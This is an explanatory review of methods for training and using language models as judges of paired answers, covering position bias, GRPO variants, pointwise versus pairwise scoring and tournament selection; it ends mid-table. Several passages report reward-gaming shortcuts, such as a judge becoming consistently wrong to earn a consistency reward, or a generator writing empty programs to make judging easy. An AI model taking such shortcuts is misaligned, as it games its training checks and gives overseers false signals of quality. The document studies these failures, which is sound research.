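In the worked example, the judge picks the wrong answer in both orders on 10 pairs, so swapping accepts these verdicts and averaging leaves them wrong. The definitions in *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar, 2026) likewise describe the judgement a model would give without unwanted bias as "not necessarily correct".

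Other biases can cause such errors. Soumik gave the five judges pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one with formatting such as headings and bullet points. Four of the judges strongly preferred the formatted version when their verdicts were averaged over both orders. On a sample of 30 pairs, those four chose it 73% to 97% of the time, while two people chose it 57% of the time. Accepting only verdicts that stayed the same when the answers were swapped barely changed this preference, since the formatting moves with the answer.

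## Training a judge to give the same verdict in both orders

Developers can also train a judge until swapping the two answers no longer changes its verdict, so that it needs only one prompt per pair. Where the judge used to change its verdict, it may now pick the better answer in both orders or the worse answer in both. Both outcomes make the judge more consistent, but only the first makes it better at telling which answer is better.

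### Learning from pairs with a known answer

Most of the recent work uses reinforcement learning, in which a model produces outputs, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. This suits judging, because a program can easily check whether a verdict of A or B is right. The usual method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO):

1. The judge receives a question and two answers, and the researchers know which answer is better.
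2. It writes several critiques, each ending in a verdict, and the verdicts can differ.
3. A program gives each output a reward, such as 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one.
4. The program subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. This gives the output's advantage.
5. Training makes outputs with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

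If two of five verdicts are right, the average reward is 0.4 and the standard deviation is 0.49, so each right verdict has an advantage of 1.22 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.82. If all five are right or all five are wrong, every advantage is zero and the judge learns nothing from that prompt.

Plain GRPO is a poor remedy for strong position bias. A judge that always picks the first candidate is right whenever the better answer comes first and wrong whenever it comes second. Plain GRPO treats the two orders as unrelated prompts, and all verdicts within each order earn the same reward, so every advantage is zero and the bias remains.

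### Rewarding only verdicts that are right in both orders

In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's Llama models as judges on 22,000 pairs of answers that needed no human ratings. For 5,000 mathematics problems, the worse answer had the wrong result. For 17,000 everyday requests, a model altered the request and answered the altered version, and that answer served as the worse one for the original request.

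The researchers put both orders of each pair into the same training batch, which they call a position-agnostic batch. They also tried rewarding the judge only when it is right in both orders. The table shows how versions of the 8-billion-parameter judge performed on PPE Correctness, a set of about 12,700 pairs with checkable answers. The single-order figures are averages of the paper's results for the two orders.

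| Training | Single-order accuracy | Consistent accuracy | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.4% | 30.2% | 44.1% |
| One random order per pair | 58.0% | 38.3% | 36.7% |
| Both orders | 58.8% | 39.1% | 36.8% |
| Both orders, stricter reward | 58.3% | 43.9% | 28.7% |

Ordinary training for correct verdicts improved discernment by about four points. Adding the second order made almost no difference to the flip rate. The stricter reward raised consistent accuracy by another 4.8 points, but single-order accuracy fell slightly, so this last gain is one of consistency. (The published columns don't add up exactly, so differences of half a point mean little.)

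The stricter reward can produce this result because a judge can earn it without knowing which answer is better. Suppose a judge cannot tell which answer is better in any of 100 pairs. If it always picks the first candidate, it is never right in both orders. If it always picks the longer answer, and length is unrelated to quality, it is right in both orders on about 50 pairs. Its single-order accuracy is about 50% either way. Consistent accuracy can therefore rise from 0% to about 50% just because the judge has replaced one arbitrary rule with another.

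The improvement in consistency also transferred poorly to harder pairs. On JudgeBench, the stricter reward lowered the flip rate only from 27.7% to 26.0%. With the ordinary reward, the judge trained on both orders scored 63.1% in one order and 51.4% in the other. With the stricter reward, it scored 52.3% and 64.6%, so the gap was about as large but favoured the other order.

The main J1 judges, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, were trained with both orders and the ordinary reward, so the stricter reward did not contribute to their headline results. Whitehouse and colleagues also trained a pointwise judge, which scores each answer separately and so can't be biased by the order of the answers.

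### Comparing verdicts across the two orders

Xu, Zhou and colleagues changed the advantage instead of the reward. Their method, EIS-GRPO, treats the two orders as equivalent starting points ("equivalent initial states"). The judge writes 16 outputs for each order, and each output's advantage is the sum of two terms:

advantage = (R − mean of all 32) / (standard deviation of all 32) + (R − mean of its own 16) / (standard deviation of its own 16)

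Here R is the output's reward, which depends on the verdict and, to a smaller extent, on correct formatting. The first term, the joint term, compares the output with outputs from both orders. The second, the per-order term, is ordinary GRPO within one order.

For the judge that always picks the first candidate, the per-order term is zero for every output. But 16 of the 32 outputs across both orders are right and 16 are wrong, so the joint term is +1 for each right verdict and −1 for each wrong one. With the joint term, training discourages the judge from picking the first candidate when it is the worse answer. These examples leave out the formatting reward.

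The joint term doesn't work well alone, because it doesn't adjust for how hard each order is for the judge. Suppose the judge is right in 12 of 16 outputs in one order and 4 of 16 in the other. The joint term gives every right verdict +1. The per-order term gives a right verdict 0.58 in the easy order and 1.73 in the hard one, where right verdicts are rare and the judge has most to learn from them. Adding the two terms gives 1.58 and 2.73.

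In an example from Xu, Zhou and colleagues with a wider range of rewards, the best outputs in the weaker order get only 0.28 from the joint term, but 2.02 from the two terms together. Their experiments support the argument, since training with the joint term alone left consistent accuracy on JudgeBench unchanged at 49.1%.

### What happened to the flips

Xu, Zhou and colleagues trained CompassJudger-7B on about 10,000 pairs of right and wrong answers to mathematics and logical reading questions, and named the resulting judge J4R. EIS-GRPO raised consistent accuracy on JudgeBench from 49.1% to 56.9% and consistency from 68.9% to 81.1%.

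The paper reports only these two measures. The last three columns below are calculated from them, as in the earlier example of 100 pairs.

| Training | Right both times | Wrong both times | Flips | Single-order accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting judge | 49.1% | 19.7% | 31.1% | 64.7% |
| GRPO, one order per pair, balanced | 52.0% | 21.4% | 26.6% | 65.3% |
| GRPO, both orders as separate prompts* | 51.7% | 26.0% | 22.3% | 62.9% |
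| Joint term only | 49.1% | 20.3% | 30.6% | 64.4% |
| EIS-GRPO | 56.9% | 24.3% | 18.9% | 66.3% |

*This version trained for twice as long as the others.

With EIS-GRPO, the flip rate fell by 12.3 points (43 pairs). The share of pairs judged right in both orders rose by 7.7 points (27 pairs), and the share judged wrong in both orders rose by 4.6 points (16 pairs). These are net changes, and individual pairs may have moved in other directions.

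Single-order accuracy rose by only 1.6 points, or 11 more correct verdicts out of 700, so most of the improvement in consistent accuracy came from the judge giving the same verdict in both orders more often. Of the 43 pairs where its verdict stopped changing with the order, it settled on the correct answer in 27 (63%). That is somewhat better than chance, but with so few pairs the difference from 50% could be partly luck.

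The results were similar on ReasoningJudgeBench, a set of 1,483 pairs that the same researchers built to cover more kinds of reasoning. The flip rate fell by 11.9 points, while the share of pairs judged right both times rose by 7.4 points and the share judged wrong both times rose by 4.6. By the same calculation, single-order accuracy rose by 1.4 points.

Training on both orders as separate prompts raised the judge's consistency by almost nine points but lowered its single-order accuracy by almost two. In most of the cases where training stopped the judge from changing its verdict with the order, the judge now chose the wrong answer in both orders.

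These consistent mistakes matter to anyone who shows a judge both orders and accepts its verdict only when it is the same in both. The starting judge gave the same verdict in both orders on 241 JudgeBench pairs and was right on 71% of them. After EIS-GRPO training, the judge did so on 284 pairs and was right on 70% of them. Users get more verdicts they can accept, but those verdicts are no more likely to be right than before.

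EIS-GRPO still did better than the other versions on both consistency and implied single-order accuracy, and took no longer to train than balanced GRPO. But it needs a large group of outputs. On ReasoningJudgeBench, its consistent accuracy was 45.0% with 32 outputs per pair but about 41% with 16 or 24, which is roughly what balanced GRPO scored with 32.

Training on reasoning also made the judge worse at some other tasks. Its accuracy fell from 83.3% to 77.8% on a test of helpful and harmless replies and from 70.0% to 67.7% on long answers, although it rose from 64.2% to 66.9% on summaries. The same training improved accuracy on all three when it started from Qwen2.5-7B, a general model that was a weaker judge.

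### Rewarding agreement itself

A third design, PA-GRPO (permutation-aware GRPO), handles multiple-choice questions as well as pairs. *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (Zheng, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) collects different orders of the same question into a permutation group. A pair has two orders. Four options have 24, of which training uses five: ABCD, BCDA, CDAB, DABC and DCBA. Across the first four, each option appears once in each position. The fifth varies which option follows which, because B directly follows A in three of the first four.

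The method changes both the advantage and the reward. The advantage compares each output with the whole permutation group, so it has the joint term but no per-order term. The reward is +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one, plus a consistency reward and small adjustments for length and format.

For pairs, the program matches each output in one order with an output in the other. Both get +1 if they pick the same answer and −1 if they don't, whether or not the answer is right. For four options, an output gets +1 if it picks the group's most common answer and −1 otherwise. If two answers tie for most common, every output gets −1.

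The table compares the average reward per verdict on one pair under the three kinds of reward. These averages are calculated from the published rules and leave out the length and format amounts.

| Outcome on one pair | Ordinary reward | J1's stricter reward | PA-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right in both orders | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Right in one order | 0.5 | 0 | −1 |
| Wrong in both orders | 0 | 0 | 0 |

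PA-GRPO is the only one of the three that rewards a consistent mistake more than a flip. The ordinary reward is higher for the flip, and J1's stricter reward is the same for both. The reward for correctness still makes the right answer the best outcome, but when the judge can't find it, PA-GRPO pushes the judge towards consistent mistakes.

Zheng, Yuan and colleagues trained three models on people's votes between chatbot answers and on multiple-choice questions, then tested them on seven benchmarks. The table shows some of the changes from plain GRPO to PA-GRPO.

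| Model and test | Single-order accuracy | Consistency | Consistent accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MT-Bench | 75.7 → 77.6% | 80.6 → 88.0% | 65.4 → 71.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, JudgeBench | 50.4 → 60.1% | 62.6 → 70.0% | 34.8 → 45.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, RewardBench | 86.8 → 84.4% | 86.7 → 88.9% | 80.2 → 80.6% |
| Qwen3-32B, JudgeBench | 61.4 → 59.4% | 74.2 → 75.2% | 45.1 → 43.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, GPQA* | 40.4 → 42.3% | 63.2 → 72.4% | 43.8 → 56.7% |

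*GPQA consists of hard science questions with four options. Accuracy is averaged over all 24 orders of the options. Consistency is the share of orders in which the model picks its most common answer, averaged over questions. Consistent accuracy is the share of questions on which that most common answer is right.*

Consistency rose in every row, but accuracy fell in two of them. The best evidence of better discernment is Qwen3-8B's rise of almost ten points in single-order accuracy on JudgeBench. The larger Qwen model became slightly more consistent on the same test but less accurate. Some of the JudgeBench figures contradict each other. For the 32-billion-parameter model after PA-GRPO, consistent accuracy plus half the flip rate gives a single-order accuracy of 55.8%, not the reported 59.4%, so changes of a few points on JudgeBench are weak evidence.

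On GPQA, the gain is only about two points when you ask the model each question once. The 13-point gain in the last column requires asking each question in all 24 orders and taking the most common answer.

When the researchers raised the weight of the consistency reward in Llama's training from 0.5 to 1 and then 2, consistency on MT-Bench rose from 86.4% to 88.0% and then 88.6%, while accuracy fell from 78.0% to 77.6% and then 76.5%. Other benchmarks did not show such a steady trade-off.

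Another experiment added each component to plain GRPO separately. For Llama on MT-Bench, the consistency reward raised consistency by 2.5 points but lowered accuracy by half a point. The advantage across orders raised consistency by 3.6 points and accuracy by 0.9 points. This is surprising because this joint term, used alone, did not improve J4R's starting judge. The results suggest that the per-order term is not always necessary. They don't contradict each other, since the two groups used different models, data and rewards.

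PA-GRPO's consistency also depends on the kind of swap tested. Training used the ordinary swap, in which the first answer is always labelled A, so each answer changes both position and label. The researchers later tested the trained Llama model by changing only the labels or only the order. On PreferenceBench, another set of pairs, the model was consistent on 87.2% of pairs with the ordinary swap, but on 62.8% when only the labels changed and 66.9% when only the order did. It seems to have learned to handle the swap used in training more than to ignore labels and positions altogether.

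### When accuracy rises and consistency falls

*VERA* (Xu, Razak and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for updating a judge in stages as people supply new verified verdicts. The method uses ordinary fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning, and was not intended to reduce position bias. It estimates how reliable each verdict is from the judge's internal activity just before it answers, by comparing the average activity before right and wrong verdicts, separately for each verdict the judge can give. These estimates determine which mistakes training corrects most strongly and which old examples it repeats.

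The researchers tested the updated judges on Auto-J, a set of 1,392 pairs that people labelled A, B or tie. Their main measure, agreement, counts a pair only if the judge matches the human label in both orders, so it is a form of consistent accuracy. The table compares judges before and after the updates. Its last column is again a calculation, consistency minus agreement.

| Judge | Agreement | Consistency | Consistent but different from the human label |
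|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 58.9 → 59.9% | 89.9 → 85.8% | 31.0 → 26.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 60.7 → 62.5% | 90.3 → 87.4% | 29.6 → 24.9% |

This is the reverse of what happened with EIS-GRPO. The judges flipped more often, but their rate of consistent mistakes fell by about five points. Many of the mistakes that disappeared probably became flips, which a user can at least detect by checking both orders.

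The figures don't show whether the judges also became more accurate in a single order. When ties are allowed, a judge whose verdict changes with the order may be right in one order or in neither. The 8-billion-parameter judge's single-order accuracy was therefore between 58.9% and 64.0% before the updates and between 59.9% and 66.9% afterwards. Its gain in agreement was smaller than the variation between training runs, so the larger judge's gain is better evidence that the training increases agreement.

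Discernment improved more clearly on other tests. On LLMBar, where the worse answer is superficially appealing, the 14-billion-parameter judge scored 70.2%, compared with 57.1% for a judge trained on the same kind of human votes by a standard method. But the updates also lowered the smaller judge's accuracy on the safety questions in RewardBench 2, from 81.4% to 50.4%.

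## Comparing answers against scoring them one at a time, and picking the best of many

The surest way to remove the effect of order is pointwise judging, in which the judge scores each answer in its own prompt. But the judge then can't compare the answers directly, and experiments have given conflicting results about how much comparing them helps.

### What a second candidate adds

A score of 8 out of 10 has no fixed meaning. If a judge is slightly stricter in one prompt than in the next, it can give the better of two answers the lower score. In a pairwise prompt, the judge measures each candidate against the other. Singh and Li point out that comparisons under the Bradley–Terry formula show only where candidates stand relative to each other, so they don't provide a scale for scoring one candidate alone.

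Pointwise judges can also give too many top scores. In one of Singh and Li's examples, Qwen3-4B wrote 16 programs for the same problem, 4 of them correct. When it scored them separately, it gave 12 full marks, and the selected program was too slow for large inputs. Comparing programs in pairs showed the difference in their methods, and the model selected a correct one.

Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*, give a clearer case. A competition problem asks for the smallest possible product of three positive numbers that satisfy three equations. The answer is 1/576, but assuming that all three numbers are greater than 1 gives 576. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B gave that wrong answer in 67 of 128 attempts and the right one in 45. The researchers then had it score one of the wrong solutions 20 times on its own and 20 times in random groups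 of four. The solution got 10 out of 10 in 19 of the scorings on its own, but only 1 or 2 in 17 of the group scorings.

In one of those groups, three candidates answered 576 and one correctly answered 1/576. The disagreement led the judge to check whether the numbers could be below 1, and it found the faulty assumption. It missed this possibility when it read the wrong solution alone. If every candidate made the same mistake, there would be no disagreement to prompt the check.

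### How V1 ranks candidates

Singh and Li's method, V1, has the judge score both candidates from 1 to 10 in the same prompt. The higher score wins, and a bigger margin counts for more. The weight of a comparison and a candidate's overall rating are

w = max(|r₁ − r₂| / 9, τ)

rating = (sum of w × result) / (sum of w)

where r₁ and r₂ are the two scores, and the result is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. The small minimum τ stops close comparisons from counting for nothing. A candidate that wins one comparison by 9 to 3 and loses another by 7 to 6 has a rating of 0.86, although it won only half its comparisons.

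Comparing every pair of 16 candidates takes 120 prompts. V1 uses at most 48, in two phases. The coverage phase pairs candidates at random, then adds comparisons for any that have had too few. The second phase, like a Swiss-system chess tournament, sorts the candidates by rating and pairs neighbours, preferably ones that haven't been compared, because comparisons between closely rated candidates are the most informative about their order.

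With 16 candidates, V1 raised GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy on CodeContests programming problems from 66.1% with pointwise scoring to 73.3%, and Qwen3-4B's from 39.4% to 46.1%. On 300 real software faults, with 8 candidate fixes each, Gemini 2.5 Flash resolved 33.3% with V1, 28.3% with pointwise scoring and 26.3% by taking the first candidate. The gains were largest on hard problems. On the "hard" problems in LiveCodeBench-v6, another programming test, GPT-OSS-20B's single attempts were right 40.2% of the time and V1's selections 63.9%.

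V1 made up to three comparisons per candidate in these tests, while the pointwise judge scored each candidate once. Singh and Li therefore also compared the methods at the same total of 64 model calls, which let the pointwise judge choose from more candidates. Qwen3-4B still averaged about 45% on programming with V1 and 33% with pointwise scoring. Buvanesh and colleagues instead averaged repeated pointwise scores, but this still produced more systematic errors than judging several candidates together.

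Singh and Li also trained Qwen3-4B simultaneously to write programs and to judge them in pairs. This version selected correct programs 6.5 to 7.3 percentage points more often than one they trained to judge programs one at a time. The training needed safeguards against two shortcuts. The judge could avoid large errors by giving every program a middling score, so they rewarded it only for scores close to the truth. The generator could make judging easy by writing empty programs, so they trained the judge only on pairs with at least one correct program.

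### When comparison makes a judge worse

Seeing a second answer can also distract the judge. *The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested pointwise and pairwise judging on MT-Bench and on 319 pairs from LLMBar in which the worse answer looks good but doesn't follow the instructions. The table gives each format's agreement with the human labels, with pointwise first.

| Judge | MT-Bench | LLMBar, adversarial pairs |
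|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 51.6 → 60.7% | 52.4 → 36.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 61.7 → 67.2% | 78.1 → 68.0% |
| GPT-4 | 54.6 → 67.9% | 82.8 → 77.7% |
| GPT-4o | 52.3 → 69.4% | 87.8 → 85.9% |

Four of the five judges did better with comparison than with pointwise scoring on ordinary pairs, but worse on adversarial ones. The fifth, Llama 3.1 8B, did better with pointwise scoring on both. The drop on adversarial pairs was much smaller for GPT-4o, the strongest judge, so these results may not carry over to current models.

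The advantage of comparison is probably smaller than the MT-Bench column suggests, because the researchers used the pointwise judge's whole-number scores there, and these often tie. On LLMBar, they instead averaged the judge's possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, which almost never produces a tie.

Jeong and colleagues also read the judges' explanations for 100 wrong pairwise verdicts on LLMBar. In 64 of them, the judge correctly described what was wrong with the worse answer but still chose it. Their remedy, PREPAIR, has the judge assess each answer in a separate prompt, then compare the two using both assessments. This raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on the adversarial pairs from 48.6% to 70.8% but barely changed GPT-4o's. PREPAIR takes extra prompts, though a system can reuse each assessment in later comparisons.

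*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) found the same weakness by adding distracting features to answers of equal quality, which changed pairwise preferences far more often than pointwise scores. But a pointwise judge can also fail to distinguish between answers. *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026) found no significant difference between the formats overall, partly because many models gave every reply the same score. Where scores did vary, pointwise judging could be clearly better. In one setting, Qwen 2.5 72B's agreement with people (kappa) was 0.353 when it scored replies separately and 0.245 when it compared them.

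### Ties, flips and J1's pointwise judge

Whitehouse and colleagues trained the J1 judges to reduce order effects. They conclude that their pointwise judge, which scores answers one at a time, beats their pairwise judge. They trained both on the same pairs of answers, rewarding the pointwise judge when it scored the better answer higher, so it needed no examples of correct scores.

Their measure, consistent accuracy, gives no credit for undecided pairs. A pairwise judge is undecided if its verdict flips when the answers swap order, and a pointwise judge is undecided if it gives both answers the same score. The last column below gives half credit for undecided pairs, which is what a coin toss would earn on average.

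| Judge and test | Right | Undecided | Wrong | With half credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B pairwise, PPE Correctness | 43.9% | 28.7% | 27.4% | 58.3% |
| 8B pointwise, PPE Correctness | 53.8% | 9.4% | 36.8% | 58.5% |
| 70B pairwise, PPE Correctness | 61.2% | 21.9% | 16.9% | 72.2% |
| 70B pointwise, PPE Correctness | 65.0% | 13.7% | 21.3% | 71.9% |
| 8B pairwise, JudgeBench | 45.4% | 26.0% | 28.6% | 58.4% |
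| 8B pointwise, JudgeBench | 57.7% | 8.0% | 34.3% | 61.7% |
| 70B pairwise, JudgeBench | 60.0% | 20.6% | 19.4% | 70.3% |
| 70B pointwise, JudgeBench | 60.0% | 16.6% | 23.4% | 68.3% |

*The 8-billion-parameter pairwise judge is the version trained with the stricter reward.*

On PPE Correctness, the smaller pointwise judge is right on about 10% more of the pairs than the smaller pairwise judge, but it is also wrong on about 9% more. It reaches a decision more often but is no better at deciding correctly, so its ten-point lead in consistent accuracy shrinks to 0.2 points when undecided pairs get half credit. On JudgeBench, the pointwise judge keeps a lead of about three points at the smaller size and trails by two at the larger one. These results don't show that either format is better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

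The choice between a pairwise and a pointwise judge depends on what happens to undecided pairs. If a person reviews them, the pairwise judge leaves more pairs undecided but makes fewer unnoticed mistakes. If the system must always pick an answer, the two judges are about equally accurate on PPE Correctness, and the pairwise judge can use one prompt per pair instead of the two that the pointwise judge needs.

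Ties between scores can be reduced with little extra computation. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, found that whole-number scores tied 27% of the time on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that AI agents carry out through a computer's command line. They instead averaged the possible scores, weighting each by the probability the judge gave it. If a judge gives one candidate a 60% chance of an 8 and a 40% chance of a 9, its average is 8.4. A second candidate with chances of 90% and 10% averages 8.1, though both round to 8. The finer scores raised accuracy on pairs from 73.1% to 77.5%. Their prompt, like V1's, shows the judge both candidates and has it score each one, so the method combines comparison with scoring.

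### From pairs to many candidates

Selecting among several attempts could still considerably improve the results of the strongest models. Buvanesh and colleagues report that on Terminal-Bench 4, the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds is higher than the chance that a single attempt does, by 13.0 percentage points for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 20.9 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. A system gets this gain only if it can tell which attempt succeeded.

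The accuracy of a selection system is pass@N multiplied by how often it picks a correct candidate when there is one. *FineVerify* (2026) reports that GPT-5-mini did so 80.3% of the time on a web-search test where single attempts were right 45.0% of the time. The 80.3% leaves out every question with no correct candidate, so the fair baseline is pass@1 divided by pass@N, rather than pass@1 alone. If pass@N were 75%, for example, picking at random would succeed on 60% of the questions that had a correct candidate.

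If a judge is right on every pair with one correct and one incorrect candidate, then comparing all the candidates with each other and picking the one with the most wins always finds a correct answer, if there is one. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) gives a short proof. If there are B incorrect candidates, each correct candidate beats all of them, so it has at least B wins. An incorrect candidate can beat only the other incorrect ones, so it has at most B − 1.

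Real judges make mistakes, and all-play-all tournaments require many comparisons. A knockout with 16 candidates takes only 15, but the winner must win four rounds. If one candidate is correct and the judge is right on 87.9% of mixed pairs, with independent errors, the correct candidate wins with probability 0.879⁴, or about 60%. With two correct candidates placed at random in the bracket, the chance that one of them wins is about 81%.

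The judge's errors are unlikely to be independent. If all 15 incorrect candidates make the same mistake, and the judge either always catches it or always misses it, the chance of success goes back up to 87.9%. But if one incorrect candidate is unusually persuasive, it will tend to keep winning until it meets the correct one.

Other methods use more comparisons than a knockout but fewer than comparing every pair. *OpenDeepThink* (2026) compares each candidate with four others chosen at random, in random order, and fits the Bradley–Terry formula to the results. Kwok and colleagues first arrange the candidates in a random ring and compare neighbours, so that each candidate is shown once first and once second. They then compare every candidate with the few that did best. With 20 candidates and three leaders, this takes 74 comparisons, while comparing every pair would take 190.

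### Comparing one aspect at a time

The 87.9% figure comes from *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (Guan and Du, 2026). Their method runs a knockout in which five judges vote on each match. Each judge assesses a different aspect, such as logical soundness, factual accuracy or calculation errors, and can abstain. Each judge compares the two candidates in both orders, and if its verdicts disagree, its vote goes to one of them at random.

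Guan and Du selected from eight candidate answers written by Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 or Qwen3-8B. Smaller models judged the answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. They used five tests: two sets of competition mathematics (AIME and HMMT), multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, completing a legal chess move, and finding the best chess move. The tournament came first in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and test. The table shows some of the results for GPT-5.2.

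| Selection method | AIME | HMMT | Legal chess moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 66.0% | 26.9% | 52.7% |
| Five aspect judges approve or reject each candidate separately | 78.0% | 36.6% | 62.0% |
| Tournament, five votes from one general prompt | 69.3% | 31.2% | 61.7% |
| Tournament, five aspect judges | 82.7% | 39.8% | 70.0% |

Comparison improved on separate approval when both used the same aspects. But the tournament with a general prompt did worse than separate approval in nine of the ten cases where Guan and Du tested both, including the results in this table. Comparing candidates was therefore not enough to produce the gain, and the instructions about what to look for mattered at least as much.

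The judges' majority was right on 87.9% of mixed pairs for GPT-5.2's legal chess moves, and on 78.4% to 92.3% across the other cases tested. At least one of the eight candidates was legal on 80% of these chess questions, and the knockout selected a legal move on 70.0%, a selection gap of 10 points. Guan and Du prefer the knockout because it takes only seven matches, but comparing all 28 pairs reduced the gap on these questions to about 4 points.

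On Humanity's Last Exam, selecting better among the candidate answers could have raised accuracy less than generating better candidates. GPT-5.2 generated 16 candidates per question, and on 72% of the questions none was correct. The tournament selected a correct candidate on 15.3% of the questions and an incorrect one on the other 12.7%, even though a correct one was available.

### Combining many weak judges

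Weaver, the method of Saad-Falcon and colleagues, uses pointwise scores from up to 33 reward models and judges. Some are much more accurate than others, so a plain average lets poor ones outweigh good ones. Weaver turns the scores into right/wrong votes, discards the weakest voters and estimates how accurate the rest are, mostly from how often they agree.

A simplified version shows how agreement can reveal accuracy. Suppose three judges make independent errors, and each is equally accurate on right and wrong answers. If two judges have accuracies a and b, they agree with probability ab + (1 − a)(1 − b), which means that

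2 × agreement − 1 = (2a − 1)(2b − 1)

Suppose the first and second judges agree on 74% of answers, the first and third on 58%, and the second and third on 56%. The left-hand sides are then 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12. For the first judge, (2a − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.16 / 0.12 = 0.64, so its accuracy is 90%, assuming it does better than chance. The same method gives 80% and 60% for the other two, without anyone having to mark the answers.

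These accuracies determine how much each vote counts. If right and wrong answers are equally likely beforehand, an answer that the first judge accepts and the other two reject has odds of 9 × 1/4 × 2/3 = 1.5 of being correct, which is a probability of 60%. A simple majority vote would reject it. Weaver allows each judge's accuracy to differ between right and wrong answers, and uses a small labelled sample, about 1% of the questions, to estimate how many answers are correct.

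Saad-Falcon and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B write 100 answers to each question in four tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge. On average, the first answer was right 68.4% of the time and the most common answer 72.2%. Weaver selected a correct answer for 87.7% of questions, while at least one of the 100 answers was correct for 91.9% (the pass@100), leaving a selection gap of about 4 points. A small model trained on Weaver's combined scores kept about 98% of Weaver's accuracy and used a tiny fraction of the computation to check answers.

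The method works less well when judges share mistakes, because it treats their agreement as evidence of accuracy. Adding more judges brought diminishing gains, which the researchers attribute partly to shared errors on hard questions. They also explore grouping questions by the share of answers that are correct, but calculating that share requires an answer key.

### Errors that more judging can't remove

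Asking the same judge again can correct only some of its mistakes. Buvanesh and colleagues consider every pair of one correct and one incorrect candidate. If the judge scores the incorrect one at least as high with probability p, its expected error on that pair is p, which they split into two parts:

p = p² + p(1 − p)

The first part, p², is the squared bias, where bias means any systematic error, not only position bias. The second part is the variance, which measures how much the ranking changes from one judgement to the next.

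| Chance of misranking the pair | Squared bias | Variance | Error after a majority of 11 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 8% |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.09 | Almost 100% |

The last column assumes that the votes are independent. Repeating the comparison mostly corrects the judgement on the first pair, but makes the wrong verdict more likely on the second. Position bias causes the same error every time if the order of the answers never changes, but much of it averages out if each repetition uses a random order.

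Buvanesh and colleagues use this analysis to motivate their own method, SCORPIO:

1. Shuffle the candidates and divide them into groups of four.
2. Have the judge score all four candidates in a group in one prompt.
3. Repeat with new random groups.
4. Average each candidate's scores and select the highest.

One round of SCORPIO with 128 candidates takes 32 prompts, while pointwise scoring takes 128. In tests, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3.5-4B judged their own answers. On mathematics and puzzles, SCORPIO's best accuracy was 2 to 7 points higher than that of V1 or pointwise scoring, whichever did better. On programming, all three methods reached about the same accuracy. Larger groups weren't always better, since groups of eight increased the bias on programming problems.

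More rounds made the rankings more stable, but accuracy levelled off. The selection gap still averaged 14.3 points across both models and all three kinds of problem. After 20 rounds, bias made up 66% to 87% of the ranking error, and the researchers estimate that this share would reach 91% to 99% as compute grows. That estimate extrapolates from a fitted curve, but the trend was already clear between 10 and 20 rounds, when variance fell by 19% to 28% and squared bias changed by at most 8%. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, hit a similar limit when choosing among eight attempts at Terminal-Bench tasks. Its accuracy stopped rising about 9 points below pass@8.

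V1 and SCORPIO also differ on which candidates to compare. Singh and Li found that pairing similar candidates gave 76.3% on a programming test and random pairing gave 72.5%, a difference of five of the 131 problems. Buvanesh and colleagues, using the same model and test, found that random pairs reduced variance faster, although V1 could have lower bias. Singh and Li chose among 16 candidates, not 128. Neither result settles which pairing is better in general.

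### Using a different judge

Since repetition can't remove bias, Buvanesh and colleagues tried changing the judge. When GPT-OSS-20B replaced Qwen3.5-4B as the judge of Qwen's answers, accuracy rose from 67.6% to 75.0% on mathematics and from 57.0% to 71.6% on programming. Google's Gemma-4-E4B had almost the same overall bias as Qwen on programming, but it made different mistakes. The two disagreed on 13.9% of mixed pairs, and each was right on roughly half of those. Combining such judges could correct some errors that repeating either one would not.

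A stronger judge may also succeed by solving the question itself. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) tested this by measuring how much seeing the candidate answers helped five judges with questions about videos. The weakest gained the most, even though weak judges tended to choose by an answer's position instead of by the video. Whether a judge did better than simply taking the most common answer depended partly on how strong it was. If a judge's advantage comes from solving the question, asking it for the answer directly may work just as well.

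## How accurate and stable current judges are on pairs

The best judges of 2026 pick the correct answer in more than nine in ten JudgeBench pairs, while the weakest get about a third of them wrong. These figures come from Norman and colleagues, who ran 21 general-purpose models from nine companies as judges on MT-Bench, JudgeBench and RewardBench, and collected about 541,000 judgements in March and April 2026.

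The researchers ran all the judges at temperature 0, so each model always picked the most probable next token. Where possible, they also switched off step-by-step reasoning or kept it very short, so some of these judges may do better in normal use. Stronger models have come out since.

### Accuracy and order effects on easy and hard pairs

The table shows ten of the judges. Agreement is the share of verdicts that match the benchmark's label, excluding MT-Bench pairs that people called ties.

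| Judge | Agreement, MT-Bench | Agreement, JudgeBench | Flip rate, MT-Bench | Flip rate, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 96.4% | 3.5% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 95.6% | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 85.1% | 92.0% | 4.1% | 8.5% |
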